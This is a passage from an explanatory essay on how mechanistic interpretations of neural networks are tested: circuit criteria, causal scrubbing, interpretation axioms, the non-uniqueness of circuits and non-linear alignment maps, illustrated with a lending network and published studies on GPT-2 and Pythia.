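| When two intermediate states are equal (modular addition, equivalence) | 0.000335 if they have the same effects | 1 if they must agree when rounded to one decimal place |

Some of these choices have good reasons. "A or B" means the same as "B or A", so ignoring the order makes sense. Palumbo and colleagues raised the activation strength to 2 because several weakly active neurons can together produce the answer "satisfiable" in the real network, whereas a single neuron has to be enough in the interpretation. This simplification is reasonable, but it means that γ produces activations the network may rarely have on its own.

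The analyst also chooses where to cut the network. If the network is left as one part, all four axioms require only that the outputs agree. More cuts make the test stricter, but the axioms don't specify a minimum number.

The analyst also chooses the input distribution, so an interpretation of a lender's network could have a low error for typical applicants but fail for the self-employed. The analyst chooses both translation functions too, and a complicated α can itself perform the computation that the network is supposed to perform, as a complicated alignment map can in causal abstraction.

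The remaining choices are the tolerance ε and the language of the interpretation. If values did not have to be discrete, an exact copy of a network would satisfy all four axioms with zero error as an interpretation of that network. Only the requirement that people can understand the interpretation rules this out, and Palumbo and colleagues leave that requirement informal because they consider it subjective and field-specific. They call the axioms a minimal set that is necessary but may not always be sufficient. Two auditors could therefore apply the same axioms to the same network and reach different conclusions, and different mechanisms may pass the same tests.

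### Older criteria for circuits

Before these axioms, analysts mostly validated circuits by removing components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out three criteria for validating circuits this way. It studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The circuit's components are attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

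Let F be the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of components K. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- **Coverage:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components from the circuit, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same damage. Wang and colleagues call this completeness, but it is unrelated to attribution scores that add up.
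- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

Coverage matters when a model has backups. Suppose two identical circuits run in parallel and either is enough to produce the answer. An analyst who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit, but removing it leaves nothing of the analyst's explanation, while the model still works using the other circuit. GPT-2 small has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads they had identified as copying names, F fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

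Their final circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the coverage test for random sets of components and for whole groups of similar heads. Testing every set would have taken too long, so they also searched for sets that would make the circuit fail. They found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a total performance of 3.56. The circuit therefore fails the criterion as stated, which the tests on random sets had not shown.

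The criteria also ranked two circuits in opposite orders, as the axioms did in the 2-SAT study. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backups and the heads that work against the right answer. The smaller circuit came closer to the model's performance, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46, but did much worse on coverage when they removed random sets or whole groups.

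As for minimality, every component of the full circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original performance, though some had little more. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned criteria of this kind into formal statistical tests. It found that some published circuits were larger than necessary, since removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

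These criteria establish which components matter, but not what each one computes. Palumbo and colleagues sketch how to apply their axioms to this circuit but don't evaluate it fully, because Wang and colleagues didn't specify some of the steps. For instance, the heads that suppress "John" might pass on the name itself, its position in the sentence, or both.

The axioms can also miss an interpretation's errors about redundant components. If two components do the same job and the interpretation is wrong about both, replacing one at a time may change nothing, because the other still does the job. Palumbo and colleagues propose an additional axiom that covers replacing any combination of components at once, but they have no efficient way to check it.

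Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to make a prediction, a kind of test that none of these criteria includes. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should confuse it. When they did this, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of sentences, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" again instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that people could have found such sentences without the circuit. Still, the result is evidence about inputs unlike those they used to find the circuit, whereas the four axioms apply only to the distribution the analyst has chosen.

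### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once. The analyst draws one graph of the network's computation and one of the interpretation, and states which parts correspond. The algorithm then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one component of the lender's network stores only whether the ratio is above the threshold. For an applicant with a ratio above the threshold, the algorithm can replace that component's activations with those from any other applicant above the threshold. Components that don't matter under the hypothesis get activations from a random applicant. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. By contrast, the swaps used to measure interchange intervention accuracy are often meant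 to change the decision.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which heads matter, with details of how two of them get their information, recovered 88%. Adding details about the remaining head reduced this to 72%. In another small model, the standard account of how networks continue a repeated sequence recovered only 35%. This rose to 86% after they added several more routes for information.

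As the brackets example shows, more specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. A hypothesis that treats the entire network as a single step allows no replacement that could lower the score, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. The scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much each hypothesis claims.

The method can also miss errors. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an interpretation that leaves out mechanisms working against the behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a component that stores 1/x but is interpreted as storing x. Inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so no replacement changes anything, and the false interpretation gets a perfect score. The four axioms can detect this error if the translation functions α and γ have to be linear, because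 a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points, but not if the functions can take any form.

In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote it, called the measure by far the most reasonable one. He thought few people had adopted it partly because "it makes your explanations look bad", and he believed the explanations deserved to look bad. He also wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that the negative results had led the team to stop working on interpretability. Someone on the team also commented that they were confused about how to interpret the scores. The interpretation of the modular addition network does better, and one commenter reported that it held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

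### Later proposals

Of these tests, only minimality penalises complicated interpretations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes simplicity part of the definition of a good interpretation. Each component gets an explanation, which must be enough to reconstruct what the component does to within a distance ε. The explanation "a mathematical function" is true but fails this test. The best interpretation that passes is the one with the shortest description.

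Using a distance instead of exact equality avoids the rounding problem in the modular addition study. The rule could also settle the conflict between the two readings of the 2-SAT network, but the result would still depend on the tolerance. If the limit on the equivalence error were 0.35, both readings would pass and the rule would select the simpler one. If it were 0.2, only the decision trees would pass.

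Gauderis and colleagues state that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if ε is zero. Otherwise, small errors can grow, as they can with Palumbo and colleagues' component axioms. If two later parts each multiply differences by ten, an error of 0.01 in the first part becomes an error of 1 in the output. Gauderis and colleagues' framework is purely theoretical so far, and part of its length measure depends on how hard a particular person finds the components to understand.

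The four approaches check different things:

| What the test checks | Circuit criteria | Causal scrubbing | Four axioms | Compositional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each part computes | No | Only indirectly, through the output | Yes | Yes, to within a distance |
| Errors that build up across parts | Yes, in the output | Yes, in the output | Yes | No, unless ε is zero |
| Missing backups | Yes | Not reliably | Only in an extension that is too costly to check | Only if every component has an explanation |
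| Simplicity | Yes, by excluding unnecessary components | No | No | Yes |

A short description can still be hard to understand. Barez and colleagues include human interpretability among their five dimensions and measure it partly by how much better people predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps interpretability researchers may not help a loan officer.

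*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* starts from the view that there is still no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Its method tests only whether two networks share an interpretation, without describing it. The researchers make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably work the same way.

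They tried this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implement six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 between the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the "John and Mary" task. Scores averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

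A lender could use such a test after an update to check whether the new network still works like the one an auditor examined. But the test relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the analyst has missed a backup component, as the search for damaging sets suggests Wang and colleagues may have, some variants may not share the original's interpretation.

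## Several incompatible mechanisms can pass the same tests

If a network has a backup component, two different circuits can pass the same test and each look like the whole explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the smallest possible case. It argues that interpretability research is prone to false discoveries similar to the one its title refers to, in which a brain-imaging study using standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

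### Two pathways to one output

In a lending version of the example, let X be 1 if an applicant's debts are too high and 0 otherwise. Two components of the lender's network, A and B, each equal X. The network outputs 1, a refusal, if A or B is 1, so its output always equals X.

The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes, because with B at zero the output is A, which equals X. The circuit containing only B passes for the same reason. The circuit containing both also passes, and only the empty circuit fails.

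Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied and rules out the pair, which is the only complete description of the network. No other reasonable criterion breaks the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that ignores the components' names must give them the same score.

Intervening on one component at a time does settle the matter. For an applicant with low debts (X = 0), the network refuses if someone switches on either A or B by hand. The circuits predict the following:

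| Circuit | Passes the usual test | Prediction with A switched on | Prediction with B switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Refuse | Approve (wrong) |
| B only | Yes | Approve (wrong) | Refuse |
| A and B | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Neither | No | Approve (wrong) | Approve (wrong) |

Switching on A by hand gives it the value it would have for an applicant with high debts, which is the kind of swap interchange intervention accuracy measures. Wang and colleagues' coverage criterion would also expose the incomplete circuits.

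Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that match the network perfectly. But here we knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates. In a large network, where a backup may act only in certain contexts, finding those interventions is an open problem.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They tried both of the strategies that analysts use:

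- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons.
- **Choose an algorithm, then locate it.** They took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and searched for neurons that hold its intermediate results. A match had to have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

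The first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second strategy was tried with only two formulas, both of which matched the network perfectly. There were 159 ways of locating them in the network, not counting redundant variants.

There are many readings partly because a neuron's activation can have more than two levels. In a similar network, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. An analyst who puts the cut-off between the top two levels will read the neuron as "neither input is 1", while one who puts it between the bottom two will read it as "not both inputs are 1". Each reading is consistent with some reading of the later neurons.

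The totals overstate how much the explanations conflict. A perfect circuit with a superfluous connection added counts as a separate perfect circuit. Some of the located formulas also differ only in their labels. For that similar network, the paper lists 12 ways of locating four formulas. Two of these are "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent and use the same neurons. The other two are equivalent in the same way, so only six of the 12 are distinct. Those six do conflict on which neuron holds "A or B" and whether the network uses that result once or twice.

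Méloux and colleagues then increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation under the second strategy, and none did under the first. The true counts for the first strategy are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out a large enough share of the network.

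Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has far more to learn, so the two effects would work against each other, and the experiments can't show which is stronger.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and searched its last few layers, which have only three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each remains valid when combined with all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209. A bigger network can therefore contain the same ambiguity, although the part they searched was tiny.

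### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search repeatedly and compare the results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 and the "John and Mary" task. They looked for circuits that work with all connections outside the circuit set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from an earlier result. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, produced the right name every time. These two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit.

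These two circuits are not independent backups like A and B in the lending example. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. The search method explicitly favours circuits whose removal causes such a drop in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches with the penalty, and 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common. The 11 connections alone achieve over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieve 86.7%. These results count against Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits have almost no common core. When they banned the three connections, their searches still found good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, but none for the task as a whole. Whether the three connections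 are essential therefore depends on whether the two orders count as one task.

The overlap also depends on how much of the model's behavior a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. As in the two-pathway example, a more demanding test narrowed the range of alternatives.

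The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. The theorem doesn't establish that an analyst's circuit is one of these circuits. Its assumptions include that each connection's contribution to the output adds to the others.

### One computation behind many circuits

Circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per condition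 in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one band. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions performed almost as well as full circuits. Swapping activations between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

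A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They kept six networks in which separate components handled the two rules, and ran the same analysis on them:

| | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
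|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare and common words (largest model) | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |
| Two separate rules (average of six networks) | 78.9% | 21.1% | −6% |

The method clearly detects separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

The circuits aren't fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the gap.

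Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally good summaries of one computation, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. Establishing the third would require disabling several circuits separately and together, as one could do with A and B.

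### Alternatives when the model is unsure

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons instead of searching for whole circuits. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a language model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not that all of them are necessary or that no others would do.

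Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) to the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

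Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure, as measured by the right answer's lead in score over the intermediate answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one of the models. The questions with small leads may also differ in other ways.

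There is also a simple explanation that doesn't involve separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so changing an answer mostly meant combining enough small effects to overcome the original answer's lead. When that lead is small, many combinations of neurons can do this. For an auditor, this would mean borderline loan decisions have the most alternative explanations, although nobody has tested this on a credit model.

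In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model's answers depended on them, but they did not help distinguish one city from another. An analyst who only compared zeroing them with zeroing random neurons could easily have concluded that they store facts about Paris.

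### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic response, which is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique and should be judged by how well it helps people predict or control the model. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

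This works for some purposes, but explanations that make the same predictions can still imply different interventions. In the two-pathway example, an auditor can use either A or B to predict refusals, but disabling only A will not stop the network from refusing people over their debts. Explanations that make the same predictions for every test applicant may also make different predictions for new ones.

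Others want stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes the network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. Simplicity alone won't provide that evidence. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they ask why a very different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

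Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed tests of this stricter kind. The tests use software that can prove statements about a network for every input in a continuous range, whereas other methods check only a sample. In experiments on image networks, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by sampling disagree with the network.

One of their tests requires a circuit to keep working when the components outside it take any values that some input in the range could produce. In the two-pathway example, only the circuit that contains both A and B would pass. The circuit that contains only A fails for an applicant with low debts, because B might have the value it takes for someone with high debts. However, a strict test may rule out all but very large circuits, which are harder to understand.

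*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a third position, that analysts should report every explanation that passes. If the usual circuit test is the only evidence about the lender's network, they should report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit both. The paper also recommends that analysts state which explanations they considered and which tests they used, and run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so a good match does not show that training produced the mechanism.

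Reporting the whole class is the most honest option, but a list of 910,000 explanations is too long to be useful. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead recommend repeating the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most searches find. This worked for them because the circuits had so much in common. It would fail on the two-pathway network if half of the searches found A and half found B, because neither would have a majority and the combined circuit would be empty.

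An auditor may not need to choose one explanation from those that pass the tests. If every circuit that passes uses the applicant's postcode, the auditor can report that the network uses it without knowing which circuit is right. If only some do, the auditor needs another test. But an auditor will normally have found only a few of the explanations that pass, and allowing more complicated alignment maps can add to their number.

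### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

The version of GPT-2's graph that Chen and colleagues used has about 32,500 connections, and therefore roughly 2³²⁵⁰⁰ possible circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to search for circuits. Méloux and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the difficulty is intrinsic to the search problems, which would mean that faster computers or better software can't remove it in general.

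Weaker goals require much less computation. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one component whose removal makes the circuit fail. If an analyst removes components in a fixed order, the network passes at the start and fails once nothing is left, so at some point a single removal turns a pass into a fail. The analyst can find such a point in few checks by repeatedly halving the list of components.

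Hadad and colleagues compare this with stronger notions of minimality, which they illustrate using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, v₁ to v₆. The component v₁ holds x₂, v₂ and v₃ each hold x₁, v₄ and v₅ each hold x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network outputs the XOR of these values, which always equals x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example | Checks for 32,500 connections |
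|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | About 15 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about a billion |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | No comparably cheap general method |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ | No comparably cheap general method |

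The locally minimal circuit is still three times as large as it needs to be, because removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm. Each check can also be slow, especially if it requires a proof over a continuous range of inputs. Even without such proofs, the 75 circuits in the copying study took about 736 hours on GPUs.

A search for a subset-minimal circuit also normally returns only one. The toy network has five: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. An analyst who found v₂ and v₄ would have a circuit that works perfectly with no unnecessary parts, and no reason to suspect that v₁ does the same job alone.

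## Without limits on the mapping, any network matches any algorithm

Each of the five minimal circuits in that toy network is at least a set of real components. Analysts who match a whole algorithm to a network also choose how to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If nothing limits this translation, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs it.

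### Testing an algorithm with swaps

An intervention on an algorithm sets one of its variables to a chosen value and lets the later steps run as usual. An intervention on a network does the same to some of its activations. Let τ be a function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω a function that pairs each intervention i on the network with one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

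τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening first and translating afterwards must give the same result as translating first.

The alignment map, φ, is an exactly reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of coordinates, and some coordinates may be assigned to no variable.

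The small lender approves only people with both a steady income and collateral. The proposed algorithm has two variables, income and collateral, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it approves if both are 1. Suppose the lender's network has two neurons. The first holds the number of yes answers, and the second the answer about income. The network approves if the first is above 1.5.

| Applicant | Activations | Linear map: income, collateral | Non-linear map: income, match |
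|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo (neither) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ben (collateral only) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Ana (income only) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dora (both) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The test copies the collateral variable from Ben's run into Ana's. Ana now has both in the algorithm, which therefore predicts approval. With an identity map, which leaves the activations as they are, collateral has to be one of the neurons. Copying Ben's first neuron changes nothing and copying his second gives (1, 0), so the network refuses either way and the test fails. A linear map can instead define collateral as the first neuron minus the second. Ana's coordinates then change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which correspond to the activations (2, 1), and the network approves. Every other swap between these four applicants works too, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

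Another algorithm first checks whether the two answers match, then approves if they match and the applicant has an income. It makes the right decision for everyone, but the network never compares the answers. The non-linear map in the last column still passes the test. Copying "match" from Cleo into Ana's run changes Ana's coordinates from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The map then returns Dora's activations, and the network approves, as this algorithm predicts. All the other swaps succeed as well. No linear map can achieve this, because the map has to make the comparison that the network doesn't.

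### A map that runs the algorithm itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a map exists for nearly any network and algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- From every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
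- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption can fail because ReLU units discard information. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small network and found no two with the same activations. Under these assumptions, any algorithm, provided it solves the task, is an abstraction of the network for all swaps that copy values arising from actual inputs.

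Actual inputs produce almost none of the possible activations, and a single real number has enough decimal places to identify an entire input. The proof uses both facts. It defines φ so that each coordinate identifies the whole input, so each variable's value can be computed from its coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates identify different inputs. No single input produces this combination, so the proof can define which activations φ's inverse maps it to. The combination also identifies both inputs involved in the swap, and so determines what the algorithm would output. The proof maps the combination to unused activations from which the network gives exactly that output, and repeats this layer by layer.

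In effect, the map runs the algorithm and then finds activations that make the network output the same answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that the map would work on new inputs.

### Matches with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested what maps can learn in practice by training them to make the network and the algorithm agree after swaps, then measuring their accuracy on new swaps. They compared identity, linear and non-linear maps. The non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks.

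In the first task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received four items. It had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. Identity maps generally did worst. Linear maps matched the obvious algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the network stores the two comparisons early on. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Even on untrained, randomly initialised networks, the most complex maps scored above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

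The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A perfect map should exist, but the trained map probably lacked the capacity to represent it. It reached over 99% accuracy when fitted to 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% when fitted to 1.28 million.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence because Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a known algorithm, one of two for the same logical task. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", and returns true if either is true. The other computes "P or R", and returns true if both that and Q are true. With identity and linear maps, the algorithm the network had learned scored about 100% in the second layer, while the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm the network had learned. With non-linear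 maps, the difference almost vanished. The tests used new random inputs, so a wrong algorithm can pass even when the map has not simply memorised its training examples.

The second main task was the "John and Mary" task, run on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The accuracy of the match was 100% for randomly initialised models, higher than for the small models after training.

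The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before then. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because interchange intervention accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues measured it, counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map φ can supply the right answer. Without a swap, applying φ and then reversing it changes nothing, so the network gives its own wrong answer. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of that network, even if the accuracy is 100%. An auditor who reads a high accuracy in a report should also ask how often the network is right without interventions.

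Another check is to test the maps on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed on the randomly initialised model. They mention only this failure in the main text, but they show in an appendix that on the trained model the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The test therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, but it did not compare rival algorithms.

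### How powerful a map should be

An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size, and a linear map cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is only weak evidence that linear maps are enough, because nearly all the studies they list searched with linear maps.

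An analyst who allows any map is practically certain to find a match, so a match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. There is no agreed rule for the cases in between. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are stored linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In their language-model experiment, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely than the non-linear maps' accuracy did. Their intuition is that this favours linear storage, but they admit they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

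Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A weak probe can miss information in the activations, and a powerful one can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Researchers proposed testing how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the variable it allows. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the argument.

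With a powerful enough map, a swap doesn't show that the network uses the information. Interventions then lose their intended advantage over probes, which show only that the information is present. Some of the old remedies may still help. For instance, an auditor could fit the same map to a randomly initialised copy of the lender's network and report both accuracies. If both are 100%, the result comes from the map rather than the training.

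### Swaps that open an unused pathway

Restricting analysts to linear maps doesn't remove every false match. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the analyst had in mind. They called such results interpretability illusions.

A network with three neurons can produce one. Let r be 1 if an applicant's ratio of debts to income is too high and 0 otherwise. The first neuron equals r, but the network doesn't use it to decide. The second is 0 for every applicant, and the third also equals r. The network refuses an applicant if the third neuron plus twice the second is above 0.5, so its decisions on actual applicants depend only on the third.

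Suppose an analyst examines only the first two neurons and maps them linearly to two coordinates, their sum and their difference. The analyst copies the sum from an applicant with r = 1 into the network's run on an applicant with r = 0. The sum becomes 1 while the difference stays 0, so both neurons become 0.5. The second neuron is now active, and the network refuses. A swap in the opposite direction sets the second neuron to −0.5, and the network approves. The swaps let information about r from the first neuron change the second, which is normally inactive but can influence the decision. Every swap therefore has the effect that the algorithm predicts, though neither neuron affects any actual decision.

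Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating results, and that they depend on the definition of causality. In the example, the sum of the two neurons is a cause if a cause is anything one can use to control the outcome, but not if a cause has to be at work in ordinary runs. An auditor who wants to switch off a behaviour might accept the first definition, but one who wants to know why the lender refused somebody needs the second. Setting both neurons to zero for real applicants would show that the sum fails the second definition, because no decision would change.

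### Implementation without explanation

Long before neural networks became common, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on naive definitions, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind, and they largely accept its conclusion. A suitable map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one while leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues consider this enough to call the algorithm implemented, whatever the map.

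They deny that every implemented algorithm explains the network's behaviour. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as understand the cases they have observed, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with prediction. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child really compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the same success with arrows instead of faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

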